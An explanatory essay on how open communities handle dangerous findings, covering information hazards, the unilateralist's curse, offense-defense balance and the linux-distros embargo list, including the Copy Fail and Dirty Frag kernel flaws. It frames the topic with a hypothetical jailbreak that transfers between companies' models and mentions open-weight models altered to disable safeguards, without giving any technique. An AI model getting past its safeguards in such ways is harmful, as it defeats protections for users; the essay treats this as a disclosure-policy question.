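# How open research communities handle dangerous findings: software security, community biology, open machine learning and alignment research

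## Why open communities find dangerous results hard to handle

Research communities that anyone can join do serious work in software security, biology and machine learning. Many of their members are volunteers who know each other only by username, and much of their discussion is public. Sometimes a member finds something that could help an attacker, and the community has to decide whom to tell and when, usually without knowing who its members are.

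A volunteer testing a language model might find a jailbreak, an input or technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. It works a second time, and then on a different company's model. The volunteer wants to know whether it is new, and would naturally ask in the project's chat channel. Hundreds of accounts can read that channel. Their owners include safety researchers, students and perhaps one or two employees of the company that made the model, but nobody knows who is behind the rest. The volunteer cannot ask the question properly without describing the technique, and describing it there amounts to publishing it. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, also notes that it is hard to find the people who could reduce a danger without announcing that the danger exists.

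### Hazards from true information

The volunteer has a dual-use finding, a result that people can use both to protect or benefit others and to harm them. The model's developer could use it to repair the safeguards, and anyone else could use it to get past them. Taken literally, the label fits a great deal of ordinary science, so the US government's biosecurity policy of May 2024, which the National Academies' *Biotechnology-Based Case Studies* (2026) reproduces in part, defines a smaller class called "dual use research of concern". This is life-sciences work that one can reasonably expect to yield something a person could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. How much modification a result needs is a useful test in other fields too. A working jailbreak can do harm as it is, while someone would have to do much more work to cause harm with a paper showing that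 some type of safeguard tends to be brittle.

The wider term is information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set aside false information, remarking that many of the ways it causes harm are obvious. The paper catalogues information hazards but does not estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

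Three of the hazards in the catalogue matter in a chat channel. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in this case, the exact text of the jailbreak. An idea hazard comes from a general principle, which may be all a capable person needs, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. A volunteer who posts "I won't share the prompt, but here is roughly why it works" avoids the data hazard but still creates an idea hazard. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because an attacker has many possible methods to search through, and a busy thread of experts worrying about one of them shortens the search.

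Deleting the message may not help much. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. A moderator who removes a post that several hundred readers could see takes the same risk on a smaller scale.

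### Communities that do without vetting

A weapons laboratory deals with most of the problem of dangerous results before anyone has found one, by vetting people, which means checking who they are and whether to trust them before giving them access. Vetting keeps out some of the people who would misuse a result and limits how many people know about it. It also leaves the institution with names and signed agreements, so a person who leaks has something to lose. An open-participation community, in which anyone may contribute without a check on identity, background or intent, has none of these protections by default. Three such communities have had to work out substitutes.

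Open-source security is the work of finding and fixing flaws in software whose code anyone can read. Its best-known project is the kernel of the Linux operating system, which accepts changes from anyone willing to sign them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* asks for "a known identity" and refuses anonymous contributions. Signing certifies that the contributor has the legal right to submit the code, but involves no check of their background or motives. The rule required a real name until the kernel's founder, Linus Torvalds, relaxed the wording to avoid scaring away people who go by another name.

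Community biology, also called DIY biology, consists of people who run experiments in garages, kitchens and shared laboratories outside universities and companies. In a 2021 survey cited by Eireiner (2025) in *Make your own laboratory*, 92% of respondents had at least some college education and 76% held, or were studying for, a degree in the natural sciences. But community biologists have no employer supervising them. Most community laboratories partly make up for this with checks that apply mainly to the project and less to the person. According to *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, they allow only work at the lowest biosafety level and usually send proposals to a safety committee.

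Open machine learning covers the groups that build and publish AI models, data and code for anyone to use. The volunteer's chat channel most resembles this field. EleutherAI, for instance, runs on a chat server that anyone may join, and nearly every channel is public. In *EleutherAI*, an account of the group by its own members, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) say that they think hard before releasing a model but cannot give all discussion the same scrutiny, so they rely on community norms for that.

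Open communities are reluctant to vet people, partly on principle. Eireiner lists access for all among the core ideals of DIY biology, and EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* objects to a small elite having a monopoly on influential research. Self-interest also plays a part. Phang and colleagues describe newcomers with little background in computing who were leading projects within weeks, and a credential check would have turned them away. Vetting is also a burden. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, as Partnership on AI observes, so somebody has to examine the claims, which takes resources and invites accusations of gatekeeping.

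Some open-source projects have recently moved slightly towards vetting contributors because they were flooded with worthless AI-generated contributions. Vouch, a system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto that Willison (2026) described in February, lets a project accept contributions only from people a trusted participant has vouched for. Anyone can still read a public project, however, and readers are the larger worry when a finding is dangerous.

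### The unilateralist's curse

The finding is likely to get out even if every reader of the channel is honest and wants to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. It describes a group in which each member can take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery. Each wants to take it only if it serves the common good, and each judges its value with some error. If the step is harmful, most members will realize this and hold back, but it will still be taken if one member misjudges it. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic member, and the larger the group, the further that person's estimate tends to be above the true value.

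Put numbers on it. Say that 200 members know of a finding that nobody should post more widely, and that each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that any one member holds back is 0.99. The chance that all 200 do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, about 13%. So the chance that at least one of them posts it is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

With ten members the risk would be just under 10%, and it passes 50% at 69 members. To reduce the risk to 10% for 200 people, each could make this mistake at most about once in 1,900 such judgements, which would be hard for anyone to achieve.

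The general formula is P = 1 − (1 − p)^N, where P is the chance that at least one person wrongly takes the step, N is the number of people able to take it, and p is the chance that any one of them does so. The paper derives p from the step's true value, V*, which is negative when the step is harmful. Each person estimates this value with a random error, and wrongly takes a harmful step if the estimate is above zero. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and V* is −1, p is about 16%, and four people are enough to bring P to roughly one half. A p of 1%, as in the 200-person example, corresponds to a V* of about −2.3, so nearly everybody in that example recognises that the finding is bad to post.

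The 87% figure assumes that each of the 200 people has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to release the result, and that they decide independently. The assumption of independence raises the estimate, because people in a chat channel read each other's messages and come to share opinions. If all 200 judged exactly alike, the risk would be only 1%. Real groups lie somewhere between, and shared opinion has its own danger, since one persuasive but mistaken message can sway many people at once. Under any plausible correction, the chance of release still rises with the number of people who know.

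Vetting for good intentions would not remove the curse, because the model already assumes them. Vetting helps here only by making N smaller. The paper gives a historical example of people who published on principle. In the late 1970s, by its account, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep quiet. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy fed the Cold War and kept policy out of public view.

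Bostrom and colleagues propose three solutions. One is for the members to pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Open communities are naturally inclined to do this, but Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing the information is sometimes the very step in dispute. For example, a volunteer who opens a thread to ask whether a jailbreak is safe to discuss has already started discussing it.

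Members can also correct for the curse privately. Before posting, they can ask what the finding is probably worth, given that everyone else who knows of it has chosen to hold back. Sensible auction bidders similarly bid below their own estimates, knowing that the winner is usually whoever overestimated most. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, as the paper assumes, a member of a two-person group should act only if the apparent benefit exceeds 0.54, and a member of a four-person group only if it exceeds 1. This method requires no communication, but members must estimate the size of the group, which they can only guess in a public channel.

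The remaining way is for members to think what they like but defer to the decision of the group, or of one person in it: "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member decide, removes the bias towards action, although that member can still make mistakes. A majority vote does better and, in the paper's five-person simulation, comes close to the result that all-knowing members would achieve. In a precedent from biology, American researchers agreed in 1974 to halt recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the risks together, and the halt held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975.

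Those researchers could identify one another, but an open channel has no list of eligible voters. One concern raised in the paper is that a participant might join the vote while intending to go ahead whatever the result, and anyone on a public server could do this. Giving the decision to a named person or small team seems the more practical form of deference, since it works without a list of members. A project's security contact has the same role as the tallest member in the earlier example, but is chosen for better reasons.

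Deference can also block useful work. Bostrom and colleagues show that the curse holds in reverse wherever any one member can block an action. Suppose a community keeps a finding private if anybody objects. If each of 200 members has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful finding, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 87%. This error is harder to notice because failing to build a defence doesn't produce a visible incident. Partnership on AI adds that a company may describe a restrictive release policy as responsible when its purpose is to protect intellectual property.

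The strongest reason to doubt the argument is historical, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* acknowledges it. Much of what people now count as progress began with individuals who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, takes this as a concession that the record does not support the theory, which goes a little too far. The original paper says it is unclear whether more conformity would have helped, and suggests that people may remember the successes better. More usefully, it argues that the curse matters most where nothing else holds people back. A cautious bureaucracy may therefore need more unilateral action, but members of a community whose channels are public by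 default, and who earn credit by sharing, probably have very little else to hold them back.

### When publication helps defenders

The curse explains why a harmful disclosure is likely, but it assumes that the disclosure is harmful. That assumption is often false for security findings, because defenders learn from the same publication as attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines which side gains more.

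How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The skill an attacker needs therefore depends on what the researcher releases. A paper describing a software flaw helps a fairly expert reader, while an exploit (working code or instructions for using the flaw) helps people with hardly any skill. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether the warning is new to them, how many people will work on a solution once they hear it, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it.

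Software does well on nearly all of these. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives limited protection. Security researchers therefore customarily practice coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and then publishes it on an agreed date. The period of secrecy before publication is called an embargo.

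The argument for publishing is weaker in fields where fixes are hard to develop or distribute. Some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, so details of how to make those viruses give defenders little to work with. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. There was no cheap remedy, because locks all over the world would have had to be changed by hand. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The researcher had followed the habits of computer security, where fixes can be distributed over the internet.

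Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI researchers were borrowing those habits too. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social life. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, the vulnerability was that people recognise each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out scientific progress, public oversight of laboratories and the other benefits of openness, so a finding of net harm to security is only a reason for care.

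Their examples from 2020 are mostly of machines imitating people, and a jailbreak does not quite fit. If the model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can change it or add a filter for everyone at once, as a company repairs a website. In that respect a jailbreak resembles a software flaw, though it is much less certain that the repair is as complete as a software patch. Publishing an attack does not necessarily lead to a defence, either. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the studies cited in 21 surveys of the field and found, on average, 2.15 papers on attacking AI systems for every one on defending them. The count does not measure quality, and one good defence can answer many attacks, but it suggests that researchers alerted by a publication are more likely to extend the attack than to defend against it. Software may also be a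 less reassuring comparison than it was. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling of experts who lean towards the view that AI will favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

### Four questions for any dangerous finding

Three practical questions come from Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, and a fourth comes from the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom and colleagues say is worse when nobody can reverse the action. A community can ask these questions about a finding without knowing anything about its members.

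When someone can fix a flaw, telling them first and the public later serves nearly everyone. Publishing a flaw that no one can fix may still warn people, but it also helps attackers exploit a weakness that will stay open. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks. It asks those who release test results to consider how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, how easily an attacker could use it at scale, and whether a patch is possible.

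How hard a dangerous finding is to handle depends partly on who must act on it. One company can repair its own service overnight. A fix that thousands of separate organisations must install takes longer, and attackers can read about the flaw in the meantime. The finder also has to work out whom to notify, and sometimes there is no one. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, where the weakness is in human eyesight. The volunteer's jailbreak worked on two companies' models, so at least two parties need to be told, and more if it works on other companies' models.

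*How soon would others find it?* Secrecy helps only until someone else finds the same thing independently. If that is days away, a long silence mostly keeps defenders from learning about the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers can fairly consider whether attackers would find the flaw, but should not justify publishing it on the grounds that another researcher will publish it anyway, because every researcher can say that. They want each researcher to ask what decision the whole field should make.

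Once a developer publishes a trained model's parameters, known as open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Nobody can then withdraw it, whereas a developer can withdraw a service that runs on its own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have already altered many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to switch off their safeguards, beyond the original developer's control. A jailbreak that works on an open model will keep working on each copy until its owner replaces that copy.

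Ideas are even harder to take back once shared. Open alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and it can produce jailbreaks as well as capability insights, which are ideas that would make AI systems more capable if others used them. A capability insight contains no flaw to fix, and there is no vendor to warn. Researchers have to decide whether to share one based on how soon others would reach the same idea and the fact that sharing it can't be undone.

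## The private mailing list of the Linux distributions

Flaws in programs can usually be fixed, and people in software security have spent almost four decades working out how to tell those who can fix them before anyone else. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student, spread across the early internet and clogged thousands of computers. The people trying to stop it had no agreed way of reaching each other. DARPA, the US defence research agency, responded by funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now known as CERT/CC. Anyone who found a flaw could report it to the centre. Its staff then contacted the companies responsible, waited for a fix and published a warning, a pattern that coordinated disclosure still follows.

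The early version of the process had no deadline, and finders complained that companies delayed acting on their reports. Some abandoned the process and immediately posted everything to public mailing lists. Deadlines were a compromise between waiting indefinitely and publishing at once. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not the company had a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began in 2014 with a limit of 90 days, which has since become customary.

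These arrangements assume a company that can prepare its fix in private. An open-source project often can't, because its developers write the fix in public, and anyone who studies the change can work out the flaw. Jason Donenfeld, a kernel developer, argued in a dispute over disclosure rules that attackers who read the public log of changes already have the vulnerability, so further delay only holds back the official announcement.

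Most Linux users get their open-source software from a distribution such as Debian, Arch Linux or Gentoo, rather than directly from its authors. A distribution's maintainers gather thousands of programs into an operating system and send out updates. When the original project, which the distributions call "upstream", publishes a fix, each distribution still has to build and test its own update before its users receive the fix.

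A private mailing list called linux-distros exists to shorten that wait. The distributions' security contacts learn of a flaw a few days before everyone else, so they can have updates ready when it becomes public. Openwall, an open-source security project, runs the list. It also runs a sister list that includes other operating systems, and a public list, oss-security, where every flaw reported in private is supposed to be disclosed eventually.

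### One report from start to finish

On the morning of Tuesday 18 August 2026, somebody told the private lists about a flaw in the text editor Emacs that could let commands run on a user's machine without a click. The report appears in Openwall's log (2026), which records when each flaw reached the lists and when it became public.

The lists' rulebook, Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, advises anyone with such a finding to consider telling the upstream developers first. A fix should then be ready for the distributions to apply, and the developers can object to the lists' short deadline before it takes effect. Anyone who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel must first tell the kernel's own security team and wait for its fix.

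Openwall wants the private list used only for unpublished flaws of medium or high severity that the distributions could do something useful about during the embargo. Minor flaws should go straight to oss-security. If the fix is already in a public repository, Openwall generally treats the flaw as public too. It makes exceptions for some kernel flaws and for less serious ones in the download tool curl, and warns that any other request for an exception may well be refused.

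The reporter then sends an email, preferably encrypted. The server encrypts it again for each recipient's personal key, but the subject line stays readable, so it shouldn't reveal the flaw. The subject must also contain "[vs]", which filters out spam and shows that the sender has read the rules. Anyone who meets this requirement can write to the lists, but only members can read the messages.

The email must propose a publication date no more than 14 days ahead. Openwall prefers less than seven days and considers one day a reasonable minimum, although a few hours' warning may help in extreme cases. The Emacs reporter first suggested "Friday" and then settled on 10am on 21 August, three days away. A reporter who hears nothing within 48 hours should write again to check that the message arrived.

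During the embargo, members may share the report only with colleagues on their own distribution's team who need it to prepare the fix, and each colleague must first accept the same terms. Members may not share it with the rest of their company or with its customers. In rare, extreme cases, they may also use the report to protect the servers on which their users' security most depends, provided the change reveals as little as possible. They may not release the fix early, even without explaining it, so a company that sells a distribution can't quietly protect its paying customers before everyone else.

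On the disclosure date, the reporter must post to oss-security with enough detail for people outside the private lists to fix the flaw. The Emacs post went up on the Friday evening, about eight hours late and 3.37 days after the first report. On 5 October somebody reported that the fix was incomplete. Under the rules, a follow-up that needs secrecy restarts the process with a new disclosure date. This follow-up became public six days after it was reported.

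If the reporter has shared an exploit that is not essential to explaining the flaw, Openwall's policy is that the public post can leave it out. Openwall encourages the reporter to publish the exploit 1 to 30 days later and to say exactly when in the first post. Its rule of thumb is that a reasonable delay is the time someone else would need to develop the same exploit independently. This small staged release gives distributions outside the private lists the description they need immediately, and it gives updates time to spread before the exploit reaches people who could use one but not write one.

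In 2017, the members' duties included checking that reporters who had promised to post an exploit later did post it. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, objected to this kind of pressure in August 2023, in an exchange that appears in Solar Designer (2023), *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*. Solar Designer is the handle of Openwall's Alexander, who administers the lists. Tarreau argued that an exploit sent to help with testing may contain code copied from elsewhere or need an employer's permission before publication. He said that reporters who know everything they send will be published have to be careful about what they share with the people fixing the bug. Solar Designer replied that reporters could send such material directly to individual developers, as people already do on public lists. By October the lists had relaxed their rules, as Tarreau (2023) noted in *Documentation*,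 a patch to the kernel's instructions. The current policy lets reporters withhold the exploit altogether.

### How a distribution joins

The lists admit organisations as members. Individuals receive the mail on behalf of a distribution, each with a personal encryption key. In *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists* (2017), Solar Designer set out the membership conditions that still apply.

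An applicant must be an actively maintained Unix-like system with a substantial amount of open-source software and with users outside the organisation that makes it. It must have a public record, covering at least the past year, of releasing fixes for security flaws within 10 days of the flaws becoming public, including some flaws that the private lists had handled. A distribution that only rebuilds another one's software has to explain how early notice would help it, since it would presumably wait for the original distribution's fix anyway. Members also have to take part in the relevant public communities, accept the rules, use encrypted email and help run the lists.

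Finally, somebody has to vouch for at least one of the people applying. That can be an existing member, or a person who has been active on oss-security for years and has no tie to the applicant. The first representative to join can then vouch for teammates.

Several of these conditions concern whether a distribution would use the warnings more than whether it is honest. Solar Designer explains the 10-day rule by noting that membership gives a distribution a head start of about a week, and never more than two. A distribution that is very slow to release fixes would gain very little from that. Every extra reader adds to the chance of a leak, as in the unilateralist's curse, so it makes sense to admit only those who will use the warning.

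This vetting needs no background check, because an applicant's fixes, release dates and past conversations are already in public archives. Members form a small vetted circle inside an open community, and anyone may start to build the track record needed to join, though starting can be hard. In January 2017 Solar Designer told a hopeful newcomer to get more involved first. Another participant, Kurt Seifried, asked how, given that there were so few ways into this kind of work. In *linux-distros subscription*, Solar Designer (2017) suggested occasional security reviews of upstream software.

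Applications are public as well. In October 2023 an unnamed poster, who claimed to work for one of China's largest cloud providers, asked how to become a representative. Solar Designer replied that the poster should read the criteria and post a request like everyone else (*How can I join the linux-distros mailing list and become a representative?*, 2023). A week later openEuler, a distribution that began at the Chinese company Huawei, applied. The archive of the public list, *oss-sec* (2023), contains more than 20 messages about the application, the last from late December.

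A patient attacker can build a track record too. One contributor to xz, a compression tool that most distributions include, spent about two years earning its maintainer's trust and then hid a back door in it. The private lists helped to limit the damage. They received the report on 28 March 2024, and it became public 28 hours later (Openwall, 2024). The attacker had gained control of a program's code rather than a seat on the lists, but both depend on the same sort of evidence. Requiring someone to vouch for each applicant helps somewhat, because it puts that person's reputation at stake, but that person can also be deceived.

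### Whether a community project can keep a secret

Until 2017 the members had mostly taken the rules on secrecy for granted. Solar Designer wrote that this had worked well, apart from a few gray areas, and then put the duties in writing. A member who shares or uses a report beyond what the policy permits must tell the reporter and the list as soon as the mistake is discovered, and say how far the information has spread if that is readily known. The member's organisation must then investigate and report the exact extent of the leak and what it is doing to prevent another. The policy's passage on leaks names no penalty. Its main purpose seems to be to warn the reporter early enough to bring publication forward.

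An application in October 2023 led to a dispute over whether some members could meet these duties. Solar Designer applied for the security team of Rocky Linux, a free distribution built from the code of Red Hat's commercial one, and of CIQ, a company that supports Rocky. He would normally have judged the application himself, but he asked others to review it in a message that Gompa (2023) quotes in *linux-distros list membership application*. Part of the argument, which continues in Hecht (2023), *linux-distros list membership application*, was about whether rebuilding Red Hat's security updates counted as a track record.

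Neal Gompa, a developer of the community distribution Fedora, objected more generally to counting community groups in an application. Rocky's volunteers work in special interest groups, and Gompa wrote that community groups "are ineligible to join because they cannot keep anything secret". He argued that an open project could obey an embargo only with some mechanism for private controls, which would go against the way a community works.

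Jeremy Stanley, who is on a community team that coordinates the handling of security flaws for a large open-source project, disagreed. In Stanley (2023), *linux-distros list membership application*, he recalled that his project's embargoes had broken early because developers who worked for a distribution felt pressure to tell their managers, or their employer's security group, about fixes they were writing or testing. Members of the community team had not caused the leaks. Stanley concluded that company employees were, if anything, the greater risk.

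That runs against the usual argument for trusting employees more, that they have a job to lose. A job can also give them a second loyalty, to an employer who would like to know about vulnerabilities early. Stanley's evidence is one coordinator's memory of one project, with no count of leaks, so it does not establish that volunteers are safer in general, but it does show that being employed is no guarantee that someone will keep a secret.

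Morten Linderud, who had handled several embargoes for Arch Linux, answered that the community distributions Debian, Arch and Gentoo were already on linux-distros, and that nothing stopped a project from passing patches to the right volunteers under an embargo. Linderud (2023), in *linux-distros list membership application*, also pointed to Gentoo's written agreement with its package maintainers about information it has not yet published. The linux-distros rulebook also cites Gentoo's internal policy as an example of how a team can bind its own people before sharing a report with them.

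Gompa claimed that community distributions could not keep secrets at all, and these working examples are good evidence against that, though they don't prove that such distributions never leak. He also made an exception for projects with private controls. Stanley described the controls his project uses: a bug tracker that can later make a private report public, tests that developers can run on their own machines, and an agreed way to review code in private. The remaining disagreement is about whether a project with these controls is still open. Stanley, who had given conference talks on the subject, accepted that secrecy and openness conflict but thought a project could balance them. The balance is easier to strike because the secrecy covers one report for a few days, and everyone can read about the flaw afterwards.

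Gompa later applied through a similar group, a special interest group within CentOS, another relative of Red Hat's system. Lind (2024), in *linux-distros application for CentOS Project's Hyperscale SIG*, named him as one of three people who would join on its behalf. Somebody on the list asked whether Gompa, as a Fedora developer, would also be allowed to handle patches for Fedora. Volunteers often work on several projects, so a rule that keeps information inside one distribution's team has to be clear about which team a person is on when a report arrives.

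### Why the deadline is short

The two-week limit reduces the time in which a secret can leak, but it is also meant to ensure that flaws are eventually made public. Donenfeld made this second argument in a message that Cascardo (2022) quotes in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*. Because nearly all embargoed flaws passed through one list, he thought, they became subject to its 14-day rule. Without that rule they might end up "languishing in embarrassed vendor purgatory forever". Cascardo, who works for the company behind the Ubuntu distribution, added that the kernel security team's own rules did not guarantee disclosure, since they let the reporter decide whether to publish the details at all.

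Stanley (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, recalled that before his project limited embargoes, some private reports had sat for years while the responsible developers ignored them. The project then set a maximum embargo of about 90 days, 6.5 times as long as the one on linux-distros. Each private report now has an expiry date from the start. The project has occasionally allowed another week or two when developers were actively working and needed time for testing. If the embargo ends without a fix, the community at least knows about the flaw, and somebody outside the usual team may be able to help.

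Stanley's project tells linux-distros about a flaw at most about five working days before publication. The customary 90 days and Openwall's 14 are therefore compatible, because developers use the longer period to understand the flaw and write a repair, and the distributions need only the end of it to prepare their updates.

Critics say the 14-day rule drives people away from the list. Johannes Segitz of SUSE, a company with its own distribution, called the rule the list's major problem. He said people work around it by sharing the information elsewhere and notifying linux-distros only when a flaw is "basically already solved and widely known". Solar Designer was content for a smaller group to work on a complex flaw privately and bring it to the list when publication is two weeks away or less, because the distributions do not all need to take part in the early analysis. But the deadline applies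 only to flaws that reach the list, so a few companies discussing a flaw elsewhere can keep it secret for as long as they like.

Some repairs take months. Tarreau described a weakness in how the kernel chose certain random numbers for network connections, which took developers and outside researchers about three months of continuous work. He thought it wrong to require publication before a fix was ready, and suggested that seven days without progress should trigger it instead. Solar Designer, guessing that this was a case from 2020, doubted that the secrecy had achieved much, because the first fix had appeared in public that July and developers kept finding and fixing problems with it in the open until October. He accepted that two weeks is not always enough. Flaws in processors, which affect many operating systems at once, can take from three months to more than a year to disclose, and he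 thought it was luck that almost none had come to the lists.

Openwall has made small changes to its rules when they worked badly. In January 2012 it extended the limit to up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication could fall on a Monday or Tuesday, but it has since dropped that allowance. The rule that a public fix makes a flaw public caused more trouble, because kernel developers put their fixes in a public repository before the distributions have had time to ship them. On 24 May 2022 Solar Designer added an exception for kernel flaws, which lets a report stay private for a while if the public fix doesn't look like a security fix. Donenfeld had wanted the old rule enforced because, he argued, attackers read the log of changes. The exception assumes that most attackers will miss a change with a dull description, so it provides weaker secrecy than an embargo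 on a flaw with no public trace.

### How long the embargoes last

Openwall's records make it possible to check whether members and reporters keep to the deadline. The figures for 2026 cover January to October.

| Year | Reports | Mean embargo (days) | Median (days) | Longest (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 93 | 20.96 | 7.03 | 307.22 |
| 2024 | 57 | 6.95 | 7.41 | 14.75 |
| 2025 | 79 | 6.95 | 6.99 | 20.16 |
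| 2026 (ten months) | 139 | 8.62 | 6.73 | 57.65 |

The median time to publication has stayed close to a week throughout, about half the time allowed. Openwall's *(linux-)distros list usage statistics by year* (2024) marks the figures for 2021 and 2022 as incomplete and unreliable, so later years cannot be compared with them.

The mean for 2023 is three times the median because of a handful of reports that everyone forgot. The one that took longest, about a flaw in the Linux kernel, arrived on 2 January with a proposed disclosure date a week later. The date slipped several times, and the flaw did not reach oss-security until 5 November. Two other reports in Openwall's log for that year took 304 and 237 days. The job of tracking embargoes had passed from Gentoo to Amazon and then lapsed. Solar Designer found the overdue reports only when he went back through the year's email to compile the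 figures (*announcing sponsorship; distros list statistics for 2023*, 2023).

Volunteers maintained the lists for more than 15 years. In 2017 Solar Designer divided the upkeep into 18 tasks, 13 of them administrative, such as reminding people of approaching dates. He complained that most of these were everyone's responsibility, so no one took charge of them. In 2023 the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, began to pay for the upkeep without gaining any say over policy, and Openwall took over the statistics and promised to keep them in real time. Solar Designer (2024) reported that nobody had mishandled any further flaws in that way by the end of 2023. The longest embargo of 2024 exceeded the limit by less than a day, and the longest in Openwall's log for 2025 was 20 days.

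In 2026 overruns became more common again. Of the 139 reports, 20 took more than 14 days to reach oss-security. Eleven of those were late by less than a day, mostly because of the time of day they were sent. The other nine were late by at least three days. Without them, the mean time would fall from 8.62 days to about 6.8, close to the level of the two previous years.

Some of the nine overdue reports were not really long-kept secrets. A flaw in the text tool sed took 32 days to reach oss-security but was public elsewhere after 11. The longest embargo of the year, at 57.65 days, began when a reporter asked for 90 days of secrecy for a supposed way to bypass the checks that protect a computer as it starts up. The report appeared on oss-security in August, labelled "AI slop" in the subject line. Another reporter withdrew a claim about the toolkit BusyBox that became public after 42 days. These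 two reports and two other overdue ones reached oss-security within one week in August, so it looks as though somebody was clearing a backlog.

A few other embargoes in 2026 were very short because details leaked or the parties gave up on keeping them secret. The shortest embargo for a new kernel flaw lasted about three and a half hours. Dirty Frag, another kernel flaw, became public four hours after the list's members learned of it.

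The lists have also become much busier, receiving about 14 reports a month in 2026, up from fewer than seven a month in 2025. These figures understate the growth in reported flaws, because one report can cover many. For example, the developers of curl reported four flaws in four messages in March and 24 flaws in a single message in October.

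## Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and the kernel's rule on bugs found with AI

In spring 2026 nobody told the linux-distros list about Copy Fail, so the list could not pass on a warning. Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes the flaw as nine years old and names vulnerability researcher Taeyang Lee as its discoverer.

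### A patch that the distributions missed

The finders reported Copy Fail to the kernel's security team on 23 March. Developers patched it on 1 April, but major distributions still had no fix ready on 29 April, when the finders announced it together with a working exploit. Openwall logged 31 reports to its private lists in March and April, none of them about Copy Fail.

Nobody had broken a rule, because no rule made anyone responsible for telling the distributions. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, like Openwall's rulebook, asks reporters to wait for a fix before contacting linux-distros. It doesn't require them to contact the list afterwards, and the security team leaves that kind of coordination to other groups. The distributions could have noticed the flaw's record in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but it was listed among 168 others.

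Each side had a reasonable defence. The kernel's developers had produced a fix in nine days, and they state in their documentation that the security list "is not a disclosure channel". Many of them also think almost any kernel bug might help an attacker, so users should install all the fixes without waiting for someone to point out the important ones. The finders had gone to the people who could repair the flaw and waited 37 days before publishing. Openwall suggests holding an exploit back for 1 to 30 days, and they published theirs 28 days after the patch. But Openwall counts from a public description of the flaw, and a busy distribution's maintainers learn much less from a patch.

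Either side could have given the distributions up to two weeks' notice by sending one email to linux-distros in the second half of April. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched on 25 June, is one attempt to give somebody the job of notifying distributions. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), it offers critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single standard process for disclosure. Its roughly 20 founding members include Red Hat, Google and Microsoft.

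### Four hours of a five-day embargo

Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, saw that the fixes for Copy Fail were incomplete. Kim found two related flaws that an attacker could combine to the same effect as Copy Fail, named them Dirty Frag, and sent the developers a patch. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did.

Kim described the danger in private while the fix went through public channels, as is usual for the kernel's networking code. The hope was that outsiders would take the fix for an ordinary repair. On 5 May the maintainer Steffen Klassert put it in a public repository. Two days later, at 15:01 UTC, Kim sent the details and an exploit to linux-distros and asked for five days of secrecy. Kim's timeline, quoted by a forum user called john_strinlai, records an agreement to publish everything immediately if a third party released an exploit during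 that period. A third party did so that afternoon, and Dirty Frag was on oss-security by 18:59.

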